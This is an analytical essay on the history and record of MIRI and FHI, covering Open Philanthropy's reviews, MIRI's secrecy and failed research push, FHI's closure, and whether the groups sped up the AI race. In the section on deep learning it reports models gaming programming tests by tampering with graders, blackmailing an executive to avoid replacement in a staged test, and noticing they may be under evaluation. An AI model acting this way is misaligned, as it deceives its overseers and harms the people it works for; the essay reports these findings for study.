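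The user may also be unable to check the AI's suggestion. If the AI proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can confirm by reading the sequence that the protein will fold as claimed. The designers might require plans that people can understand, but then the AI would be choosing its explanations partly for their effect on people. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI tells him that he will certainly die of it soon. The patient despairs and ends his life, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

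He concluded that a team building a tool would need nearly the same skills as a team building a Friendly agent. He allowed that a tool might turn out to be the best design, but thought it was no scandal that the institute hadn't discussed it, since leading AI researchers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky hadn't proposed it either. He also disputed that software naturally works by giving advice. A car adjusts its own fuel mixture and a trading program places its own orders, because asking a person each time would be impractical.

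A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post described writing programs at work that answered a question and, once they did so reliably, letting them act with as little human input as possible. AI companies later did something similar with language models, which first answered questions and now also carry out long tasks on a computer. Karnofsky was right that a very capable system could start out as something like a tool, without anybody having written it a utility function, but Yudkowsky was also right that people would go on to make it act more independently.

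Karnofsky later gave up much of his argument, as he explained in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016). He had once taken the lack of expert support for MIRI as a sign that experts had strong counterarguments. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI, he came to think that most of them had no interest in the subject and no particular reason for dismissing it. He had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but its reception surprised him, and he saw none of them use his argument about tools against it. He had also learnt more about deep learning, which trains large neural networks, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results. Reinforcement learning seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and both methods made it hard to see how a system reached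 its conclusions. He still thought tools had some potential.

He had changed his mind about the danger of AI, and about MIRI as an organisation, which he thought had improved. This didn't settle whether MIRI's mathematics was any good, which his own staff and advisers examined in the same year.

### Open Philanthropy's review

For Open Philanthropy's 2016 review, MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months that it thought particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour the work of newer staff, because it wanted to know what another new researcher would add. Four of the results dealt with the problem that logical induction addresses, and the fifth with how a system can trust reasoning like its own.

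Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and the machine-learning researcher Christopher Olah served as technical advisers, and two of them read each of the four results that MIRI had written up. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The fifth result, logical induction, went only to Christiano and Daniel Dewey. The advisers and Open Philanthropy's staff then spent a day discussing the work's quality and relevance.

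Most reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". One clear exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which built self-referential reasoning into software for checking proofs. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done it. The advisers thought the output as a whole was roughly what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They strongly agreed that this research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to AI that transformed society within 20 years.

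At its 2015 rate, MIRI would have spent about $2.5 million in 18 months, far more than a graduate student costs. But that money also paid for workshops, administration and other research, and the five results were a selection that favoured recent hires. The comparison with a student is damaging, but it can't measure MIRI's overall productivity.

MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed unless they had far more time to discuss the work with its staff. If so, the reviews are weak evidence of failure, but MIRI also couldn't cite expert opinion as evidence of success. The prediction was partly wrong, since one reviewer was impressed by the paper on proof-checking. Christiano, who had thought about the subject for longest, was relatively optimistic. This fits MIRI's view that the work takes time to appreciate, but it also fits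 the possibility that people who spend years on a subject come to overrate it.

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. After the review it chose $500,000, although it thought any yearly amount from nothing to $1.5 million could be defended. It warned that in two or three years it would be unlikely to keep renewing its support without a stronger case for the research.

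Within about a year, Open Philanthropy had come to think better of MIRI's research. In October 2017, it recommended a grant of $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quotes its main reason, which was that a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety had written a very positive review of logical induction. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had found nobody with comparable credentials who was as enthusiastic. It added that it wouldn't generally make a comparable grant on such a basis. According to MIRI, Open Philanthropy was open to giving more but didn't want to provide over half of MIRI's funding.

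In 2019 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years, although it saw the basic arguments for and against supporting MIRI much as before. The larger grants therefore don't show that it had reversed its 2016 verdict. The new reviewer's opinion was good evidence that logical induction was better than the earlier papers, but it did little to answer the advisers' other doubt, whether such research would help with AI built by deep learning.

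### MIRI's own verdict

In 2017, according to MIRI's history page, its leaders grew more worried that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon. They began a new line of research that involved much more engineering, while continuing the mathematical work on agent foundations.

In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results private unless it specifically decided to release them. Soares gave several reasons. MIRI wanted its researchers to concentrate on making progress rather than explaining their ideas to outsiders. Some of those ideas might help people build more capable AI, which could bring dangerous systems closer. And researchers who have to ask whether each idea is safe to publish may start avoiding the most promising ones. Yudkowsky had already raised the second worry in 2013.

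The policy prevented outsiders from testing most of the institute's new work, building on it, or learning from it which approaches to avoid. Karnofsky had already criticised the institute in 2012 for avoiding outside tests of its abilities.

In December 2020, Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. This judgement covers only that newer line of research, though people sometimes quote it as a verdict on all of MIRI's research. MIRI kept its agent foundations team at the same size in 2021 and 2022 but did not try to expand it. MIRI has judged its research as a whole only slightly less harshly, writing in its 2024 strategy update that people had made little progress on alignment compared with what was needed, "including at MIRI".

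The 2020 statement is believable because organisations rarely exaggerate their own failures. The later statements need a little more caution, because by then MIRI was campaigning for a halt and its own lack of progress had become part of its case.

Outsiders can't judge why the 2017 research failed, because MIRI never published most of it. They don't know in any detail what its researchers tried, what results they got or why they gave up. The approach may have been poor, and a different group would have done better, or it may have been a good approach to a problem that is even harder than it looks. Only the second explanation would support MIRI's pessimism about the whole field. Outsiders also can't tell whether the secrecy kept anything dangerous from spreading or merely hid ideas that didn't work.

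### Whether deep learning proved MIRI wrong

Some critics argue that MIRI's research failed because it misunderstood the problem. In October 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch, which studies trends in AI, argued that language models had made one supposedly hard part of alignment look much easier.

Barnett used a story Yudkowsky wrote in 2007, in which someone uses a wish-granting machine to get their mother out of a burning building, and the machine blows up the building, throwing her body clear. The story illustrates how hard it is to write down everything people care about. But GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could easily recognise this as a terrible way to grant the wish. Barnett thought it could judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and that developers could consult it for those judgements. He read MIRI's writings as implying that such a judge would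 be very difficult to obtain. He wasn't claiming that alignment was solved, or that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people.

Yudkowsky and Bensinger replied that Barnett had misread them. They had always expected a sufficiently intelligent AI to understand human values, and thought the hard part was making it act on them. Bensinger had argued in a 2013 essay that a powerful AI might know what its makers wanted and not care. An AI can learn what people value by predicting text without adopting those values as its own goals.

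The 2013 strategy conversation mostly supports this reply. In Yudkowsky's example of the smiling faces, the AI understood happiness. Yudkowsky also thought that specifying the goal was only a small part of building a Friendly AI, so a model that supplied the whole specification would leave most of the work undone.

Barnett also has a point, though. In his reply to Karnofsky about tools, Yudkowsky listed four parts of the design that nobody had explained how to build, including the AI's comprehension of what its user wants. Language models now supply much of that comprehension, and they learnt it from ordinary text without anybody writing a theory of value. Steinhardt had told Yudkowsky in 2013 that an AI trained to predict people would probably form a concept of what they really want. That was closer to what happened with language models than Yudkowsky's view or Karnofsky's suspicion that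 intelligence and good behaviour might be hard to tell apart.

A language model will probably answer no if asked whether a hospital has reduced infections by merely ceasing to test for them. But Yudkowsky asks what the same model will do after its makers have rewarded it thousands of times for a lower number of recorded infections.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes cheated on programming tasks. In one case it was supposed to make a program run faster, but instead found the correct answer in the grading software and interfered with the timing. When METR asked the model whether the user wanted this kind of behaviour, it answered no ten times out of ten.

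The same month, Anthropic described a test in which it gave 16 models from several companies access to the email of a fictional business. A model that learnt that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair could blackmail him. Some models did so in more than 90% of runs, and some wrote beforehand that it would be unethical. Anthropic had designed the situation to leave the models few other choices and knew of no similar case in real use, so the test doesn't show how often models would do this in practice. Together with METR's results, though, it shows that a model can recognise a rule and break it anyway, as MIRI had said.

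Other results give Barnett more support. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, reported that they had trained o3 to read and reason about written principles against deception before acting. In their tests, its rate of covert rule-breaking fell from 13% to 0.4%. This kind of training works only because the model already understands the principles, so its grasp of human norms helped change its behaviour. However, the trained model mentioned more often that it might be in a test, which may account for part of the improvement.

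None of these models could have overpowered its makers, and MIRI's main prediction is about systems that could. The experiments are good evidence that understanding values is not enough, but much weaker evidence that good behaviour will disappear once a system no longer needs to please anyone. Barnett's argument therefore weakens the idea that somebody would have to write out human values in full more than it weakens the rest of MIRI's view.

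Deep learning creates a more direct problem for the technical programme. Developers don't give today's systems the explicit goals and known methods of reasoning that most of MIRI's theorems assume, so the doubt Open Philanthropy's advisers expressed in 2016 now looks well founded. A theorem about ideal agents may still apply to a trained system if training pushes the system towards ideal reasoning. MIRI would have to show that training does this, and how close the system gets, before anyone could use the theorem to predict the system's behaviour.

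### What can be said for the programme

MIRI's defenders say its critics judge it by the wrong standard. In 2018, MIRI described its aim as "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. Its work on the shutdown button is a good example, because MIRI's researchers found no solution that works, but it was useful to learn why the natural ones fail. But clarifying a problem reduces the danger only if somebody who builds AI uses the result, and MIRI's critics can fairly ask whether anyone has.

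The programme was also cheap at first. MIRI couldn't have investigated many approaches on its 2015 budget, and hardly anyone else was working on the problem. In 2016, Open Philanthropy saw value in having some researchers who were unusually pessimistic about standard methods and might notice ways those methods could go wrong. The small-budget argument is less convincing for 2019–2024, when MIRI spent more than three times as much each year.

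MIRI's best defence may be that it stopped pursuing a programme that wasn't working. Research often fails, and a careful group should notice when it does and change course. In 2012 Karnofsky complained that the institute had never said that it had fallen short and explained what it would do differently. By 2020 MIRI was willing to do so for its main project. It deserves credit for that, but it would deserve more if it had explained the failure well enough for others to learn from it.

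MIRI could settle part of the dispute by publishing its private research from 2017 to 2020. If it still thinks some of the ideas are dangerous, it could show them to a few independent researchers, who could report in general terms why the work failed and whether the secrecy was justified.

A longer review could test MIRI's claim that its mathematics takes time to appreciate. Several machine-learning researchers with no ties to MIRI could spend months studying its best results, with its staff available to answer questions, and record their opinions before and after. A second group could do the same with theoretical work from another field, to check whether people simply grow fond of whatever they study. The relevance of the results is easier to check. If developers start using logical induction or the research on corrigibility to design or test real systems, the advisers of 2016 were too pessimistic.

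Researchers need experiments on increasingly capable models to settle the argument about values. They could train each model with a deliberately faulty reward, ask it to judge various actions, and measure how often it takes the actions it judges to be wrong. They would also have to give it good evidence that nobody was watching. If models act against their own judgement less often as they improve, Barnett's optimism will look justified. If they do so more often, MIRI will have been right about the hard part of the problem, even though its research didn't solve it.

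## The view that the early groups founded a field

Defenders of the early groups often say their main contribution was founding a field of research, whether or not anyone in it has solved the alignment problem. On this view, MIRI's theorems matter less than whether MIRI and FHI got other people working on AI safety sooner than they otherwise would have.

Sandberg breaks field-building into steps: persuading other researchers that a topic is worth studying, showing that progress is possible, writing research agendas, setting up organisations and helping direct money to the work. People in AI safety have now taken all of these steps.

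Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured the field's size in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for terms associated with AI safety or AI ethics, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers. They counted 2,874 papers purely on safety, about 3% of the total. The count leaves out company reports and papers that appeared only online, but it includes papers on subjects such as how well a system copes with unfamiliar data, which machine-learning researchers had their own reasons to study.

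### What Sandberg claims for FHI

FHI's best example is AI governance, the study of how governments, companies and other institutions should manage AI. Allan Dafoe started a programme on it at FHI in 2017 and published a research agenda the next year. The programme became FHI's largest team, and in 2021 it left Oxford to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. FHI researchers also began publishing at AI conferences, partly to answer AI practitioners who doubted there was any real science in AI safety. From 2018 FHI paid young researchers to spend two years there, because applicants for its ordinary jobs often seemed too narrow.

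Sandberg concedes that outside collaborators did most of the field-building on many of FHI's topics. But he lists existential risk and "astronomical waste", the argument that any delay in settling space loses an enormous amount of potential value, among the concepts "originally invented at FHI". Bostrom published on both before FHI opened in 2005, so the credit belongs to him rather than the institute.

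Sandberg attributes FHI's successes largely to patience. FHI took up subjects before they were fashionable and stayed with them. He thinks long-term money with few conditions is more useful than a large grant. FHI hired people for two or three years at a time and offered an extension to perhaps 30% of them, which let it take chances on unusual candidates. He also says that FHI neglected its relations with the rest of the university, several times misjudged how its messages would come across there, and relied on an informal structure after it had grown too big for one.

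### Two accounts of the closure

Sandberg puts most of the blame for FHI's closure on Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring or raising money, and many of its researchers left. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it wouldn't renew the remaining staff's contracts. Sandberg recalls that one small grant took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it.

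The journalist Tom Ough interviewed people on different sides of the dispute and tells the story in an article (Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*) and, at greater length, in a book (Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*). The two overlap so much that they amount to a single source. Ough never worked at FHI, but his independence has limits. Asterisk, the magazine that ran the article, discloses that it receives money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's biggest donor. The faculty's chair declined to comment, and the university sent Ough only a general statement about how it reviews its research structures, so most of his evidence about the faculty comes from FHI's side.

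Even so, FHI looks worse in Ough's account than in Sandberg's. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The university reprimanded staff for using Gmail and for travelling without risk assessments, and the faculty paid for a guest's SIM card that FHI had forgotten to cancel. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy, and this was poorly received. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his letter, he praised Bostrom as a thinker but said that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university.

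Niel Bowerman, once FHI's assistant director, thought the faculty wanted papers in prestigious journals, while FHI wanted ideas that could improve the world. FHI had also become larger than the faculty it belonged to. The Global Priorities Institute, which studied similarly broad questions in the same faculty but in a more conventional academic style, outlived FHI. This suggests that the faculty objected less to the subject than to the way FHI worked.

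A scandal made matters worse in January 2023, when Bostrom published, with an apology, a 1996 email in which he had called black people less intelligent than white people. Oxford suspended him and investigated. In August it told him it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. According to Bostrom, Oxford said it closed FHI because it lacked the capacity to manage the institute, and that the email had nothing to do with the decision. Ough notes that Oxford has not contradicted his account.

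The dispute also hindered research. Jan Kulveit led a project at FHI that forecast the spread of Covid-19. A philanthropic funder offered to pay for worldwide forecasts that could have warned of a second wave, but the expansion never happened because the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the money would have paid outside software engineers.

The closure did little visible damage to AI governance, whose main team had left FHI three years earlier. This could be because FHI had successfully passed its work on or because the field had never needed FHI, and the closure doesn't show which.

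### Three ideas and where they went

Corrigibility has the clearest history. In October 2014, MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced it as "a new problem area". The paper itself, by Soares and colleagues, appeared at an AI workshop in Texas the following January. Roytburg and Miller included "corrigibility" and "shutdown problem" among the terms they used to find safety research. In January 2026, Nayebi (2026), a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, presented a paper at a workshop in Singapore. It cites the 2015 paper and restates its five conditions as the definition of corrigibility. Nayebi is very unlikely to have chosen the same unusual word and five conditions independently, so the 2015 paper influenced this work.

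The idea is harder to trace into the AI companies. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them not to deceive the people responsible for them or undermine those people's ability to correct, retrain or shut down the models. This closely resembles the 2015 definition, but any company selling a powerful AI would want to be able to switch it off, so the history of the people involved is better evidence. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, took part in the 2013 strategy conversation, which ended on this problem. He had encountered the problem about a year before MIRI announced the paper, although this doesn't prove that Anthropic's rule came from MIRI.

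A second idea, instrumental convergence, is that AIs with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Bostrom set it out in a 2012 paper and then in *Superintelligence*. According to Sandberg, FHI formalised arguments that people interested in AI safety were already discussing. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had published a similar argument in 2008. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models would use blackmail to avoid being replaced. The researchers were looking for a danger that somebody had already predicted, so the earlier theory probably influenced their choice of experiment, but the credit belongs to several people, only some of whom worked at the early groups.

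The third is the practice of asking AI researchers when they expect advanced AI. Sandberg and Bostrom ran a survey at FHI in 2011, and Bostrom and Vincent Müller ran another soon afterwards. Dafoe and FHI's Owain Evans worked with Katja Grace on the 2016 survey that AI Impacts repeated in 2022 and 2023. Sandberg says FHI "pioneered" such surveys, which is too generous, because the British AI researcher Donald Michie had polled computer scientists in the early 1970s. But nobody turned Michie's poll into a regular series, and FHI's contribution was to make such surveys a regular practice.

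### Where the people went

Several people who worked at FHI later had influential jobs elsewhere.

| Person | Role at FHI | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | AI safety researcher | Helped develop a widely used training method; led alignment at OpenAI, then joined Anthropic |
| Daniel Dewey | AI safety researcher, hired in 2012 | Assessed MIRI's research for Open Philanthropy |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Administrator | First executive director of CSER |
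| Owain Evans | Alignment researcher | With two FHI research scholars, helped create a test of AI truthfulness that major developers still use |
| Stuart Armstrong | AI safety researcher, hired in 2011 | Co-founded a company that is trying to develop safe AI |

The training method in Leike's case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's answers and developers use these comparisons to train it. Ough's article says that the method underlies every major language model and credits Leike with helping to create it after a period at FHI. Ough's book also credits Paul Christiano. But the 2017 paper that made the method well known came from OpenAI and DeepMind. FHI can claim to have employed one of the method's inventors early in his career, but not to have invented it.

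Careers like these are easy to over-interpret. Anyone who wanted a job in AI safety in 2014 had few places to apply, so FHI may mostly have attracted people who were already committed. It could still have helped them by paying them to work on the subject before universities or companies would. Researchers could estimate how much it helped by tracking the applicants whom FHI narrowly turned down. If most of them ended up in AI safety anyway, FHI made little difference to who entered the field.

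*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), the field's first widely used technical agenda, has a similar history. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety back to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but credit the paper with turning their philosophical concerns into technical research. It described five problems: how to avoid harmful side effects, stop systems from exploiting flaws in their reward, supervise them when people can't check everything, keep their exploration safe, and help them cope with unfamiliar conditions. Four of its six authors, Amodei, Christiano, Olah and Steinhardt, also advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI's research that year.

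These four knew MIRI's ideas well and were mostly unimpressed by the research they reviewed. MIRI may have drawn them to the subject even though they rejected its methods, or they may have found MIRI because they were already interested. Letters or notes from before they first met MIRI's staff would be better evidence than their memories.

### "Superintelligence" and the 2023 statement

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is the best evidence that the early groups influenced opinion, because it came out in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT, when no AI system could have caused so much concern by itself. The book was a *New York Times* bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it in public. Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the risks of AI. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee, and Sandberg dates a substantial rise in FHI's funding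 to the book's success. But people can buy or praise a book without agreeing with it, and the companies whose leaders admired this one went on building more powerful systems.

The one-sentence statement of May 2023 is weaker evidence. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, asked people to agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed, but many of them may have been reacting to ChatGPT, which had been released six months earlier. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known signatories, said that month that he had expected AI to take 30 to 50 years or more to surpass people, but that its progress had changed his mind.

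Three company heads who signed had a longer history with the early groups. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind spoke at FHI's first AI conference in January 2011, Amodei debated MIRI's strategy in 2013, and Altman had praised Bostrom's book. All three had therefore heard the argument years before they had a product like ChatGPT. The early groups probably had some influence on their decisions to sign. They also had other reasons, since executives may gain from being seen to take a danger seriously.

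### Whether the field would have appeared anyway

Concern about AI alignment predates the early groups. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Five years later the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Neither warning led to a field of research for about forty years. The idea alone was therefore not enough to start one, but what was missing may have been better AI rather than a better organisation.

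In 2007 FHI used much the same approach to promote whole brain emulation as it did for AI safety, with a workshop and then a detailed research roadmap. Sandberg says that activity has grown steadily since, but that emulation is still a "small and somewhat specialized field". AI safety researchers now produce hundreds of conference papers a year. FHI put much more effort into AI, which explains some of the difference. Most of the rest is probably due to progress in AI itself, which gave safety researchers systems to study and gave companies a reason to pay them.

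Roytburg and Miller found 2,959 papers purely on AI ethics, slightly more than on safety. AI ethics grew out of the study of technology and society, critical theory and applied ethics, and MIRI and FHI had much less influence on it than on safety research. Growing interest in AI can evidently produce a field of this size without them. But the ethics researchers concentrated on present harms, such as bias and unfair treatment, and seldom worked with safety researchers. About 83% of the collaborations they measured stayed within one of the two communities. The early groups may therefore have affected which dangers of AI people studied more than the number of people studying them.

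Machine-learning researchers would certainly have found some of the same problems on their own. In the 1990s, people who used simulated evolution to design virtual creatures found that some creatures exploited errors in the simulation instead of learning to move properly. Today's developers would have noticed models cheating on programming tests even if Yudkowsky had never written about smiling faces. But researchers in 2014 would have had less reason to study how an AI might resist being switched off, because no system could do that then. Work that began before a problem appeared in real systems is therefore the strongest evidence that the groups changed what people studied, and work that began afterwards is much weaker evidence.

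Ough thinks that without FHI the world would still have invented AI governance and begun to consider whether AIs might have feelings, but that it would have taken longer to recognise the dangers of AI and would have had fewer trained people. He doesn't say how much longer. A gain of two years might be very valuable if those people used it to develop better safety methods, but worth little if they spent it on theories nobody used. When Ough asked Bostrom about FHI's record, Bostrom said it was too early to tell.

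A head start could also do harm if it gave the field the wrong assumptions. Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, told Ough that a good part of FHI's research was low-quality and perhaps even harmful to people's understanding of global risks. She objects to treating AI, pandemics and climate change as separate dangers, and would rather study the institutions and incentives that produce all of them. FHI's usual reply is that such work is worthwhile but unlikely to bring quick results, especially from a small institute.

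Seth Baum, who works at a think tank on catastrophic risks, was kinder. He thinks the picture of a single AI breaking out and taking over the world has become outdated, because companies are building many systems instead of one. But he wouldn't quite call it a mistake, since no comparable AI existed when Bostrom made the idea popular, and he credits FHI with supporting its public claims with serious research. Even if Baum is right about the technology, researchers trained to think about a single AI could apply much of what they learnt to a world with many systems. Corrigibility, for example, matters for any system that people may need to switch off.

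## The view that they hastened the race to build AI

Several people who took the early groups' arguments seriously later started AI companies instead of safety institutes. Critics conclude that groups such as MIRI and FHI hastened the race to build AI, and so brought the danger they warned about closer.

On this view, the groups taught that AGI might come within decades and would be more powerful than any earlier technology, and some people who believed this decided to build or fund it, often because they thought they would be more careful than others who might build it. Their companies are said to have started earlier or with more money as a result, which brought capable AI systems closer. There is fairly good evidence that the founders knew people in the early groups or had read their work. It is much harder to show that this changed when the companies started or when capable AI systems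 arrived.

### DeepMind's founders and their first investor

DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, has the most direct connection to these organisations. Wei Dai cites an account in which Shane Legg, a co-founder, first came across the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Yudkowsky still wanted to hasten AI then, so the account doesn't show a warning about AI having the opposite effect.

Legg himself credits the inventor Ray Kurzweil for his views on when AGI would arrive. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he formed them in about 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book convinced him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that this would give people more and more reason to look for algorithms that could use them, and that during the 2020s developers could train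 a system on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. Legg could have heard of AGI from Yudkowsky and got his dates from Kurzweil, so both accounts may be true. But even without Yudkowsky, he might well have entered the same field.

Zack Davis, who writes on LessWrong, has corresponded with the journalist Cade Metz about Metz's planned book on the ideology behind DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Davis thinks Yudkowsky had more influence in these circles than Kurzweil because people used to science and technology found Yudkowsky's arguments more credible, though Legg does not fit that explanation well.

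Legg did have other ties to Yudkowsky's circle. His thesis, on a formal definition of machine intelligence, won a research prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute, according to TEDAI's *Shane Legg*. In a 2009 lecture he predicted that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 and might be impossible to control. Sebastian Mallaby, the biographer of DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis, told the podcaster Tim Ferriss that this lecture led to the founding of DeepMind (*Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*). But Legg and Hassabis did research at the same neuroscience unit in London, so they would probably have got to know each other without the lecture.

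The Singularity Institute's clearest contribution to the race was introducing Hassabis and Legg to Peter Thiel. According to a *Book Review* of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, Legg took Hassabis to the institute's Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, also records that Hassabis met Thiel at the conference, which Thiel funded, but it cites no source. Thiel's investment firm, Founders Fund, then paid about $2 million for half of DeepMind. The investment is documented, but the story of the introduction depends on a few people's memories of one event. Mallaby's version probably relies a good deal on Hassabis, with whom he talked for more than thirty hours, according to CFR, the think tank where Mallaby works.

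DeepMind had few other potential investors in 2010. Mallaby told Ferriss that most people thought the idea was nuts. Before Thiel, the closest Hassabis had come to a real investor was David Gammon, a financier who saw something religious in AGI. Even at Founders Fund, most of the enthusiasm came from one partner, Luke Nosek. The others kept asking what the product would be, and the firm backed out of leading DeepMind's third funding round at the last minute.

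On the other hand, Hassabis had wanted to build powerful AI since he was 17, and probably wouldn't have given up after a few refusals. Another *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, on LessWrong, mentions that Thiel stopped investing by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. If Thiel was right about "mainstream", other investors would presumably have been interested by then, so the introduction gained DeepMind two or three years at most. But the reviewer finds "mainstream" a bizarre description for 2012, and the price alone may explain Thiel's decision.

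Jaan Tallinn's fund joined only DeepMind's second and third funding rounds, and ended up with about 1% of the company. Critics sometimes name him as another of its original backers, a claim he has corrected.

### OpenAI and the wish to be safer than DeepMind

OpenAI is connected to the early groups partly through DeepMind. Mallaby told Yascha Mounk, in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, that Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, had been proclaiming his fear of AI since 2012, when he first met DeepMind's Hassabis. People often trace that fear to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Musk praised when it came out in 2014. If Mallaby is right, the book can only have strengthened a fear Musk already had.

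Mallaby describes the first discussions between Musk and Sam Altman about OpenAI as being all about safety, and in particular about being safer than DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. An email that became public through a lawsuit fits this account. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email is better evidence than anyone's later memory, but Altman had a reason to emphasise that worry, because he was trying to win over a rich man who already distrusted DeepMind.

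In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) mentions only that Altman thinks Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel Prize. That makes the compliment sound much friendlier than it was, because Altman was crediting Yudkowsky with speeding up a technology that Yudkowsky thought would probably kill everyone. Altman thought it safest for AGI to come soon and improve gradually.

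Altman is a good witness to his own reasons for starting OpenAI, although he was writing more than seven years later and about a prominent critic of his company. He had no part in DeepMind's funding, so he is a weaker witness on that. It is hard to believe that Yudkowsky accelerated AGI more than the researchers who worked out how to train deep neural networks. Some critics add that Yudkowsky admits he helped bring both companies into existence. In one online exchange about this, the person replying only vaguely remembered such a statement.

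How much an introduction or a book mattered depends on how unusual it was to take AGI seriously. Altman recalls that in 2014 working towards AGI was "cancelable" and could ruin a career, according to Fortune (2025). He had to pursue the researcher Ilya Sutskever to get him to join. This makes the early groups look important, because few other people would have encouraged anyone to try. It also seems to conflict with Thiel's opinion that the field was already too mainstream two years earlier. The two men may have been talking about different things, since by late 2012 machine learning was attracting commercial interest but few researchers said openly that they were trying to match the human mind.

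### Anthropic and its funders

Anthropic's founders had the closest ties to the safety community, but the company can't have started the race, because it began in 2021, after OpenAI had built GPT-3. Two of the founders, Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah, had advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI's research in 2016. Legg told Patel that he had known Amodei since "2005 or something" and had talked with him on and off about AGI safety. He didn't say when those talks began, but if they began early, Amodei may have come across the subject years before he debated MIRI's strategy in 2013.

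The early groups' financial links to AI companies are easier to trace than the influence of their ideas, because the evidence doesn't depend on people's memories. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, of $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a leading donor to effective altruist causes, led the next round in 2022. Open Philanthropy had also granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board in return. Some of the early groups' main donors therefore directly funded companies that build advanced AI.

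Anthropic's founders were already building large models at OpenAI, so their departure moved talent between companies as well as creating a new competitor. Mallaby told Mounk that they left because they thought OpenAI wasn't safe enough, just as OpenAI's founders had worried about DeepMind. Someone who believes that AGI is coming, and that its first builder will shape the future, has a strong reason to start a rival company whenever the leader looks careless. Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that this kind of competition would make developers neglect safety, and some of his readers later helped to create it.

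### Warning people and building an AI

In the 2025 debate, Byrnes blamed any acceleration on Yudkowsky's publicity about superintelligence, not on the plan to build a Friendly AI. He pointed out that DeepMind's technical approach was very different from the institute's.

The history of the three companies mostly supports Byrnes, although he admits he wasn't around at the time. The companies' stories involve a talk, a book, a conference and an introduction to an investor, but no founder who copied the institute's designs or feared that it would finish first.

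In practice, the institute used publicity to raise money and find researchers for its own project. But Michael Vassar, who later ran the institute, said in a conversation that Davis recorded in 2025 that everybody's goal had always been to get people to check a few simple arguments about the danger. He and his colleagues had assumed that if powerful people understood such a threat, they would step in. This may explain why the institute didn't expect its audience to start companies instead. Vassar was looking back 17 years, though, to a time when the institute also meant to build the AI itself.

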